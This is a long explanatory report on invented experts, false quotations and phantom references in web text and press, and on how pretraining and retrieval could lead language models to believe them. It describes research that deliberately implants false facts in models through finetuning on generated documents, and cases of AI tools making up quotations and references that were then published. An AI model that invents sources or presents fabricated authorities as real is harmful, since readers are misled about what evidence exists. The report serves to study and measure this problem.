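# Fabricated authorities in web text and their effect on language models' beliefs

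## What fabricated authorities are and how a model could come to believe them

A fabricated authority is a person, quotation, publication or institution that a text presents as support for a claim, although the authority does not exist or never made the claim. The practice is far older than the web. Ancient religious books circulated under the names of patriarchs who had not written them. In 2009 hoaxers set up a "Levitt Institute" solely to get Australian news outlets to report that Sydney was the country's most naive city, and the outlets did. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on web text. Many also search the web while answering, and they generate a growing share of its text. So in principle, an invented professor in a gardening article can affect what a model tells people about soil, even after the professor's name is no longer attached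 to the claim.

### From web page to answer

A language model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce text, software picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

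The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining. Developers feed it the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this over a pretraining corpus, a large body of text taken mostly from web crawls. The procedure doesn't check whether sentences are true. If many pages credit a claim about soil to the same invented scientist, training makes that claim and that name more probable in the same way as it does "Louisiana".

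*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of fully open models, reports that the largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and attributes most of the model's knowledge to this stage. After pretraining, developers finetune a model on much less text. They train it on demonstrations of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Finetuning mostly shapes behaviour, but it can also implant facts. Researchers use it for this purpose in synthetic document finetuning, where they further train a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

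In retrieval, software fetches pages when someone asks a question and places them in the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which named the technique, contrasted the "parametric" memory in the weights with a searchable store that developers can replace when the world changes.

A false claim can therefore reach an answer through the model's weights or through the prompt. A claim in the weights appears in every conversation that touches on it, with no indication of its origin, and deleting the web page after training does not remove it. It can be traced only if developers publish their training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that searches an open model's 4.6 trillion training tokens for exact matches with its answers in about four and a half seconds. They warn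 that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A false answer also does not prove that the source was false. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pretraining produces errors even on flawless data, especially about isolated facts. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

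A claim in the prompt is easier to deal with because an operator can log the page, read it and remove it, and the model may identify it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into a marked field of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

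A citation does not prove that the model took the claim from the cited page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages, such as a year, with a false one, then repeated the question. The claim came from the passages if the model switched to the false value, and from its weights if it repeated the original. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from the weights. In the four models with three billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. Because these models are modest by current standards, the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems, but the same test can be used on those systems.

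It would be simpler to ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) removed or swapped the document after the model had answered, and the model's report of its source never changed. They found that such reports depend on internal state left over from producing the answer, but did not establish how often the reports are right in general. The two routes also interfere with each other. Models often ignore a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining, as Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

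### What it means for a model to believe a claim

In this report, a model believes a claim if it is disposed to assert it, use it in related tasks and maintain it when challenged. This definition leaves open whether models are conscious. It draws on dispositionalism, a family of philosophical views about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists the dispositions that these views usually cite in people: assenting to a statement, being surprised if it proves false, accepting what follows from it, and relying on it when carrying out plans.

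One standard objection is that behaviour also depends on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. A language model's behaviour similarly depends on its instructions. A model told to answer only from a given document will repeat that document's errors regardless of what it learned in training, so a test of belief has to vary the instructions.

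Some philosophers prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the behavioural evidence is thin because nobody can pay a model for an honest forecast, whereas researchers can inspect every number in it. They set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), each a matter of degree. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges care with the word "belief", but grants that less care is needed as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and finds that almost all the theories of belief it surveys allow agents built on language models to have beliefs.

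For practical purposes the more useful question is whether the word helps to predict anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. They put 16 differently worded requests to each model about the same case, for instance whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For a yes-or-no decision j they assumed

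logit Pr(yes on j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

so that a single degree of belief, together with two constants for each request, has to account for all the answers. They inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. The exercise covered uncertain yes-or-no questions and no planted falsehoods, but it suggests that talk of belief is reasonable for current systems, provided that one asks more than once.

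A model asserting a claim once is weak evidence that it believes the claim. Software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a claim that the model would produce in one run out of five will eventually appear in someone's screenshot. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, like "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked about the same fact. Rephrasing the question alone changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model.

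The same model can also pass one test of belief and fail another. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth" by use in related tasks, resistance to challenge and internal representation. The researchers trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model applied the law in physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. If a chatbot repeats a made-up expert's claim once, that shows little more than that it can produce the claim.

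### The kinds of fabricated authority

An invented expert is a named specialist who exists only in the texts that cite them. A false quotation attributes to a real person words they did not say. A phantom reference cites a work that does not exist (also called a ghost, hallucinated or fabricated citation in the literature). Journals and institutions can also be invented, like the Levitt Institute. A text may also cite a real source that does not support the claim.

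Court filings give clear examples because judges look up the citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) classifies such cases. A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case nobody has been able to find. Another plaintiff quoted a sentence as coming from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, but it does not appear there. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, for a point about defamation that the court never made.

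Phantom references rarely look odd. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how models assemble them from new combinations of surnames from the right field, a respectable journal or conference, and a title close to that of an existing paper. This can make a fabricated reference hard to distinguish from a real one with errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a hand count of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were entirely invented and 27 were real papers with some details corrupted. A reference is better called faulty than fabricated if its details still lead a reader to one identifiable paper and that paper supports the claim.

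Real sources cited for claims they do not support are an awkward case because they are so common. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, distinguish nine ways of getting a source wrong, from altering a number to presenting a finding about Twitter as one about all social media. They also cite a review of medical journals that put the share of such errors at 25.4%, with 11.9% serious. Most of that is human carelessness, and *GhostCite* (2026) notes that even references to non-existent works predate generative AI. These cases still count as fabricated authorities because the definition does not depend on intent. But a survey that includes them along with invented experts will report a far larger problem than one that leaves them out, so the two figures should not be compared.

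Circular citation is a related problem in which several sources seem to confirm a claim but all lead back to one origin. It can arise without anyone inventing anything.

### Borderline cases

A real expert who writes under a pseudonym is not a fabricated authority. The statistician William Gosset published as "Student", but he had the relevant knowledge and had done the work. If he had also claimed a professorship at a university where he had never taught, that credential would have been fabricated.

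Composite characters are a harder case. If a magazine merges five nurses into one "Maria" and tells its readers so, it isn't presenting her as a real person. But a crawler may split up the page, or a search tool may return only the paragraph that quotes her. The model then receives Maria without the note, so to the model she is no different from an invented expert. Satire can lose its context in the same way. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

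Some invented names, especially those with common surnames, are bound to match a real person's. The authority is still fabricated as long as the person described, with that post and those publications, does not exist. If the text gives enough detail to identify the real namesake, it becomes a false quotation, and the namesake has a legitimate complaint. Automated checks that only look for a matching name will miss both problems.

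A retracted paper is still a real source, so it counts as a fabricated authority only when someone cites it for something it never contained. A model that relies on what the paper did say is relying on outdated or unsound evidence.

An invented expert credited with a true claim is still a fabricated authority. Readers end up with a correct belief but a worthless reason for it. This case is valuable for research because it lets researchers separate the effect of the invented name from the effect of a false claim.

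### Misinformation and hallucination

Shao defines misinformation broadly, as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the motive. The term describes a text's content, whereas a fabricated authority is part of the support the text offers for that content. The two often occur together, but a text can cite an invented professor for a true claim or make a false claim without citing a source.

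Hallucination is a model's own error, and researchers disagree about what to measure it against. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define it as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, and use "factuality" only for agreement with the world. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if it describes a non-existent Hong Kong bookshop, but not if it faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction and notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

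A reference that a chatbot makes up is a hallucination while it stays in the chat window, and becomes a fabricated authority once somebody publishes it in support of a claim. If a later model learns the reference from that publication and repeats it, the later model is not hallucinating in the sense of *HalluLens*, because its answer agrees with its training data. Tests for hallucination in this narrow sense would therefore miss the error.

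### The argument in five premises

The worry about fabricated authorities rests on a chain of empirical claims, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

1. Fabricated authorities are common on the web. A representative sample of pages in which checkers traced every expert and reference, and found nearly all of them genuine, would refute this. Individual scandals say little about frequency, since they are by definition the cases that somebody caught.

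2. They reach pretraining corpora or search results. Developers filter their crawls and search engines demote junk, so invented experts might be plentiful on pages that no model ever reads. To refute the premise one would have to search open corpora for known inventions, put ordinary questions to search tools, and come back nearly empty-handed from both.

3. Models take up the claims attached to them. This would be false if models, after training on such text or reading it in the prompt, went on giving the correct answer. It would also be false if they merely reported what a page asserts, or dropped the claim at the first objection.

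4. The authority adds to the belief beyond the bare claim. Testing this takes a comparison between texts that make the same claim equally often and in the same words, with and without the invented expert. If the model believes both versions equally, the premise fails. Texts with experts in them tend to be longer and more detailed, so a careless comparison can easily credit the expert with the effect of the detail.

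5. Model output returns to the web and strengthens the effect. The premise fails if later corpora contain little of this output, or if models trained on them are no more prone to such claims than their predecessors. The roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens that the developers of *K2-Horizon* generated for pretraining do not settle the matter, because that text came out of their own pipelines and did not pass through the web.

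Some of these failures would weaken the argument more than others. If fabricated authorities never reach the models, it hardly matters how easily models are misled in experiments. If an invented name makes a claim no more convincing to a model, fabricated authorities are just another form of misinformation, and developers could check the claims without also checking the experts. If model output did not return to the web, the problem would still exist, but there would be no reason to expect each generation of models to make it worse for the next.

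## Invented experts and quotations in the press and on content farms

Journalists have done most of the research on the argument's first premise, that fabricated authorities are common. Press Gazette, a trade publication about the British news industry, has been looking up experts quoted in newspapers and cannot find many of them. Computer scientists have had language models invent experts, then searched the web for the names. Nobody has yet checked a random sample of web pages, so the overall share of invented experts is unknown. The existing evidence comes from places where somebody already suspected a problem, and its strength varies a good deal.

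### Who invents experts, and why

Most invented experts appear in newspapers to get a link to a company's website. Search engines treat a link from a well-known site as a mark of quality, so one in a national newspaper can raise a shop's website in Google's results. Waugh (2026), in *Named*, traces the practice to search-engine optimisation (SEO) agencies, which companies pay to raise their sites' rankings. An agency sends reporters tips from an "expert" at a client's company, a newspaper prints them, and the client gets its link. Alex Cassidy, who runs the PR firm NeoMam, points out that PR agencies have long written comments on behalf of real experts. With a language model, they can produce the comments without a real expert. The advice is mostly about homes, gardens and travel, but experts from MyJobQuote, a British website for finding builders, have also advised readers on gas safety.

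Reporters find some of their experts through request services, where journalists post questions and people who have signed up send in answers. One such service, Pressflow, gained 37 sign-ups in a couple of hours after a colleague shared a link to it in October 2025, and rejected 25 because it doubted they were authentic. Qwoted, an American competitor, has banned hundreds of PR agencies, executives and experts, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026). Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, describes real agencies that represent invented people, real people who claim expertise they lack, and fake agencies. Qwoted banned the profile of James Allen, a finance expert who had featured dozens of times in outlets such as CBS News and Business Insider. He failed Qwoted's verification, his LinkedIn profile disappeared, and the website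 of his company, Billpin, is now blank.

Some companies see nothing wrong with the practice. The travel company Global Work and Travel admitted to Waugh and Ponsford (*Faces of fakery*, 2026) that its much-quoted travel writer Jessie Chambers is not a real person. It called her "an editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff's knowledge. She is a composite character like those described earlier, but newspaper readers had no note disclosing this.

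Invented freelancers, by contrast, are credited with whole articles. In 2025 the editor Jacob Furedi received a pitch from a writer called Margaux Blanchard about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators supposedly train. Joshi recounts in *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* that Furedi searched for the town, realised that it did not exist, and took the matter to Press Gazette. Blanchard had already written for several well-known titles. Tobitt (2025) reported the first withdrawals in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, and a Press Gazette follow-up reported that the news site SFGate and the youth site Naked Politics soon took down articles too. Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, has acknowledged that AI wrote the Blanchard article it printed about journalism in Guatemala. Most of the stories relied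 on named people whom Press Gazette could not trace. The invention therefore included both the reporter and the people she quoted, and both gained credibility from the reputation of magazines like *Wired*.

Other invented bylines promote products. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) describes four apparently invented freelancers who recommended particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including *Forbes* and HuffPost. Waugh (2026) reports in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist* that several technology sites deleted work in September 2026 because they could not verify who wrote it. A publisher can also install an invented reporter on a site it already controls. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes how an AI-generated reporter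 took over the byline of a journalist who had lost their job at Clickout Media, a company that specialises in "parasite SEO" (using an established site's ranking to promote something else).

### What Press Gazette measured

The list that Waugh published in January 2026 names more than 50 experts who appear not to exist. They had featured over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. He left out real people who lack the knowledge they claim. His evidence is largely that he could not find traces of these experts. For example, MyJobQuote and two related companies put forward more than 20 who had no LinkedIn profiles, no social media accounts and no way for customers to hire them. Many of those on the list also had portraits or copy that detection software flagged as AI-generated. Press Gazette separately compiled over 500 newspaper stories based on MyJobQuote's press releases.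 These figures show that a few companies can place a great deal of material, but they don't measure how common invented experts are, because the list contains only suspected cases.

In February 2026, Waugh and Ponsford reported on a sample of 250 articles from five British newspapers (*The Sun*, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Star*). With help from NeoMam, they searched each newspaper for phrases such as "expert warns" and "expert recommends" and took the 50 most recent matching articles. Of the 250 articles, 24 (just under 10%) relied on an expert who does not exist, whom Waugh and Ponsford could not trace, or whom the newspaper had not named.

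This figure is probably too high for the press as a whole. Press Gazette picked the five titles because each had published suspect experts before, and the search phrases are typical of articles that begin as press releases. The figure also counts unnamed sources who may be real, such as a "pilot" with advice about booking flights. On the other hand, the 24 do not include the many real people with doubtful expertise, such as a carpet company's e-commerce specialist who gave advice on pest control.

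NeoMam reports from its research with Press Gazette that a much higher share of experts in such tabloid articles, 33%, were "untraceable". The share was 46% in home and gardening sections and 15% in finance. The firm's researchers looked first at the company that the expert was supposed to represent, then at trade and review sites, then at social media and personal websites. They counted an expert as untraceable if they found nothing or if they found a real person with no sign of the claimed expertise, such as a digital marketer posing as a gardener. This second criterion probably explains much of the gap between 10% and 33%, and it means that the larger figure does not measure the share of experts who do not exist. NeoMam also notes that a missing online presence does not prove that a person is invented.

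The researchers therefore measured how often a search fails. We can only infer from a failed search that the person does not exist, and the strength of that inference depends on the case. Many competent plumbers, for example, have no LinkedIn page. The inference is stronger when the person claims a job that would normally leave a public record, when the portrait is synthetic, and when neither they nor their employer will answer questions. It can still be wrong. Press Gazette listed a relationships expert from a dating website partly because a photograph published with her comments also appears under the names of porn actresses. It took her off the list after the company replied that it had not supplied the photograph and that she had 14 years of experience in the industry.

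Dr Eleni Nicolaou, who presented herself as an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared more than 30 times within a few months in *Forbes*, *Glamour*, *Vice* and other outlets, on subjects from grief to the best colour for a nursery. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no trace of her practice online. All her profiles led back to Davincified, a shop that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Her photograph and much of her writing appeared to be AI-generated, she didn't answer requests to prove her identity, and Qwoted removed her after finding that her details were false. Waugh writes only that Press Gazette could not verify her existence, which is more cautious than his headline. It is still reasonable to conclude that the art therapist these outlets quoted does not exist, even if a real person was answering her email.

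### Staff who never worked there

An organisation can check much faster whether a quoted expert exists when the expert supposedly works there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American digital-rights group that journalists often quote on privacy and copyright. In June 2026 EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today, which has no connection with *USA Today*, had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site then published quotations from an invented EFF executive director.

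Nine months earlier, EFF had documented false quotations attributed to its real staff. The technology site WinBuzzer credited EFF's legal expert Corynne McSherry with a remark about a lawsuit against Microsoft and linked to an article she had never written. WinBuzzer repeated the quotation in two later stories. The site's editor apologised and said that the AI tools he used for research and citations seemed to make up quotations from EFF in particular. In another case, the *Arabian Post* quoted a privacy advocate named Linh Nguyen, whom nobody at EFF remembers or could find anywhere in the field.

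These are among the best-established cases, because the organisation knows who its staff are and can ask them what they said. They also suggest that a fabricated authority can appear without a deliberate scheme. The WinBuzzer quotations earned EFF nothing and promoted no product. A language model writing an article about digital privacy will tend to include a comment from EFF where such articles usually have one, whether or not it has a real comment to quote.

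### How much of the news AI writes

This matters more as machines write more of the news. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 each month. A site counts if it publishes a substantial amount of AI text, does not clearly disclose it, and looks to an average reader as if people wrote it. Software flags candidates and analysts review them. In April 2023 NewsGuard had found 49 sites (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health), but it was then searching for stock phrases that chatbots produce. Some of the growth since 2023 must come from better detection.

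The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began listing fake news sites in 2024, when Google's news alerts started sending him to unfamiliar sites whose journalists turned out not to exist. By July 2025 his list had over 4,000 sites, mostly in French, and a year later it had close to 15,000. According to Press Gazette, the operators make money by selling links that raise other sites' rankings, or by getting their articles into Google Discover, the feed of suggested stories on Android phones, and collecting the advertising revenue. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites. A claim that appears on fifty of them may therefore come from a single operator.

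GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) gives audience figures for only 232 of these sites, chosen from those that Google Discover or Microsoft's MSN portal had promoted. In April 2026 the 232 sites drew 23 million visitors, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million six months earlier. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google.

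The number of content farms is a poor measure of how many authorities they fabricate. Many of their articles paraphrase or translate genuine journalism and may keep its real quotations. Others make false claims without citing anyone. In one of NewsGuard's examples, a content farm falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Invented bylines are common on these sites, but a byline is weak support for a claim, since it implies only that a reporter checked it.

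There is a better study of established newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Some newsrooms have since gone much further. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) describes a business news site where a single reporter produces more than 50 stories a day, which leaves little time for interviews.

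Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Fabricated quotations were among the typical errors, along with wrong statistics and dates, but they did not report a separate rate for fabricated quotations. If both rates held across the whole collection, AI-generated articles with a hallucinated claim would make up about 2% of all articles and human-written ones about 4.5%, because people still wrote most of the news. This estimate is very rough, since the human group had only five cases.

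AI detection also misses the case that Press Gazette investigated, where a reporter writes an article without AI but pastes in a comment that a PR agency generated with it. Russell and colleagues, for example, found what appeared to be an AI-written quotation in a *Calexico Chronicle* article that the detector had labelled as human.

These sources are less independent than they look. Press Gazette, Qwoted, NewsGuard and the newspaper study all rely on Pangram, and people from Pangram's maker helped write the newspaper study. If the detector had a systematic fault, it would affect all of them. It is somewhat reassuring that a rival detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles, and that Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022.

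### The names that models prefer

Sarah Chen, one of the imaginary EFF employees, shares her name with a researcher whom Anthropic's model Claude has invented many times. Language models reuse a small set of names for the experts they invent. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used this repetition to trace such characters from the models to the web.

They first questioned the models directly, testing nine versions of Claude, eleven of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini, though not every version received every set of prompts. In one set of 30 prompts, they asked for a single fictional expert, such as a researcher quoted in a news article about gene therapy. In another 30 they asked for a pair, such as co-authors, and in a third set they asked for trios. They then counted the names in the answers. The highest rates in any version were as follows.

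| Model family | Preferred expert | Share of single-expert prompts | Usual partner | Share of pair prompts with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | none | none |

Both of Claude's figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Elena Vasquez appeared in 20 of its 30 single-expert answers, and the couple appeared in seven of its 30 pairs. The rates are imprecise because there were so few prompts. Seven out of 30, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 41%.

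Brzozowski and Chung argue that the models produce the names as a pair, far more often than chance would predict. Their figures for Sonnet 4 alone are weak evidence for this. Vasquez appeared in 60% of its pair answers and Chen in 30%, so two unrelated names would have appeared together in about five of the 30 answers, and these did in seven. The evidence is stronger across all nine versions of Claude, with 26 joint appearances against about 13 expected by chance. Marcus Chen also never appeared when Sonnet 4 had to invent only one expert, which suggests that his name depends on the pairing.

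The invented names change from one model version to the next. The name Elena Vasquez fell to 6% of single-expert answers in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10% in Opus 4.7, the newest versions in the test. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that Anthropic suppressed the name. They have no direct evidence of that, and a change in training data could have had the same effect. Pages written with the older versions remain online, so the names are useful for detecting them.

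### From invented names to web pages and papers

The researchers next searched Google for the names. They collected 515 web addresses for the Claude couple, 460 of which had both names in the title or description, along with 714 for the Gemini pair and 816 for Elara Voss. These counts don't measure how common invented experts are, because the queries contained the names. Many of the results are also novels or audio dramas, where people expect a character such as a volcanologist to be invented.

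Other sites present the characters as real. A Spanish-language website about volcanoes, once a genuine resource, now has a team page that credits Dr Elena Vasquez with three months on the rim of Nyiragongo and Dr Marcus Chen with studying eleven eruptions. A clinic in Toronto lists Vasquez among its therapists. The clinic's staff portraits load directly from Unsplash, a library of free stock photographs, where the researchers found their original pages. Vasquez and Chen also appear as satisfied customers on commercial sites. Some web-design templates contain similar names as placeholder reviewers, so a site owner can publish an invented customer without using a language model.

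An invented name can also do harm. In January 2026 US Border Patrol agents killed a nurse named Alex Pretti, and a rumour spread on Facebook that his employer had fired him for misconduct. The fact-checking site Snopes established that the rumour's source, "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez", does not exist. Maiberg (2026) recounts the case in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*. He had also come across another Elena Vasquez, as the founder of a company that sold supposedly human-made medical research.

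To rule out real namesakes, Brzozowski and Chung searched for the combination of name, field and institution, and report finding no such person in the cases they document. They concede that some of the names may still belong to real researchers. This is most likely for Marcus Chen, a common name, and least likely for Elara Voss, a name that hardly existed before language models.

On ResearchGate, a network where academics post their work, they found 436 publication records with the names. One profile, for a Mei-Lin Zhang at a Nigerian university, lists 35 papers on subjects as varied as oil refineries, farm advice and medical imaging, with no citations. A paper on linking farmers to markets lists as co-authors Aris Thorne, a name Gemini often generates, and Elena Vasquez, a name Claude often generates.

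To see whether such records were increasing, the researchers compared surnames that models favour, such as Vasquez, with similar ones that they don't, such as Ramirez. The number of pages with favoured surnames rose sharply from December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026, while the number with comparison surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month. The researchers read up to three pages of search results per query for the favoured surnames but only one for the others. This inflates the gap, though it doesn't readily explain why the rise was so sudden.

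Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Anyone with a free account can upload a paper there and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that library systems use to track publications. The researchers searched for two journal titles they had seen on suspect papers, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither is listed in Crossref, the main registry of scholarly publications. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name, and the other 1,655 had DOIs from Zenodo and no link to any publisher's version.

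Somebody probably backdated the articles deliberately. Their stated publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps, which uploaders cannot edit, show that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April 2026. A gap of several years is normal when authors deposit old articles, but there is no sign that a recognised journal ever published these, and they were uploaded at about 25 a day.

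Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the researchers had not searched for her. Among the most frequent authors, only she has a name the models are known to prefer. Brzozowski and Chung call all 1,655 records "ghost-authored", but they sorted the records by journal and type of DOI and did not investigate each author. Working websites publish papers under both journal titles, so some of the authors could be real people who submitted work to a sham journal. There is strong evidence that the venue is false in every record, but only some of the records have been shown to have invented authors.

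As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of these records, and the study presents no evidence that any genuine paper cites them. But they are active entries in DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, and any database that collects DataCite's records can import them.

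## References to papers that do not exist

Phantom references are easier to count than invented experts because databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex list most published papers, so researchers can check millions of references. When researchers asked language models for references without giving them a search tool, even models released in 2026 invented about a third of the references. In most archives of papers, AI appears to have invented less than half a percent of the references, though that share has risen quickly since 2024.

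### How a model makes up a reference

A model learns the form of references from the reference lists in its pretraining corpus. Surnames usually come first, followed by a year, title, journal and volume number. The model also learns which of these go together, such as which surnames appear on papers about soil fungi and which journals publish those papers. This is enough to write a convincing reference, but to write a correct one the model must also have memorised the details of a particular paper, which the corpus may mention only a few times.

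Suppose that somebody asks a model for a source on compost and soil fungi. The following reference is made up for illustration:

> Lindqvist, M., Adeyemi, T. and Haas, R. (2022). Compost extracts and mycorrhizal colonisation in urban allotment soils. *Soil Biology and Biochemistry*, 171.

A model would produce this reference one token at a time, like any other text. It starts with a surname that fits the field, which makes some co-authors more likely than others. It then adds a recent year and a title built from words common in titles about compost. The text now looks like a reference to a paper on soil biology, so the name of a real journal on that subject is a likely continuation. Each choice is plausible given the previous ones, but the model never looks up whether the paper exists.

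The same procedure gives a correct reference if the paper is famous. Thousands of reference lists contain the title of "U-Net", a 2015 paper on segmenting medical images, so the real title is by far the most probable. For an obscure paper, the probability is spread over many plausible titles, and the software picks one of them. Consistent with this, *GhostCite* found that repeated requests kept returning well-known papers such as U-Net, while the invented references tended to change from one run to the next.

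A model can also remember one part of a reference and guess another. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for about 108,000 computer-science references and checked each field separately. When asked to list 15 references at a time, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-32B, got the title right for 40% of them but the authors right for only 13%. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to spot wrong fields from the model's internal activity. Each classifier worked well on its own field, but one trained to spot wrong titles, for example, was little better than chance at spotting wrong authors. The model therefore seems to have no single internal signal that a reference is fake.

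This doesn't explain why the model answers instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that internal features which respond to familiar names switch this default off. A well-known name can therefore trigger an answer even if the model knows little about that person's papers. In one of their examples, as the technology site Sify describes it, a researcher asked for a paper by the AI scientist Andrej Karpathy, and Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write.

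### How often models invent references

*GhostCite* asked 13 models for lists of 10 to 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. It counted a reference as invented if searches of scholarly databases and the web found no sufficiently similar title. The share of invented references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92% for GPT-5. These rates seem reliable for the task, since a hand check of 400 references counted as invented confirmed that 392 were. However, all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

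*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) still cites an even older study, by Walters and Wilder (2023), which found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Those figures are now of historical interest, and they don't show that GPT-5 is worse than GPT-4, because this study and the GPT-5 study requested references on different subjects and in different ways.

The most informative recent test is *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% had a title that the researchers could not find in any of four databases. Another 12.0% gave the title of a real paper but no identifier that led to it. For example,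 one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. In 30.9% of answers, the paper was real and an identifier led to it. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined.

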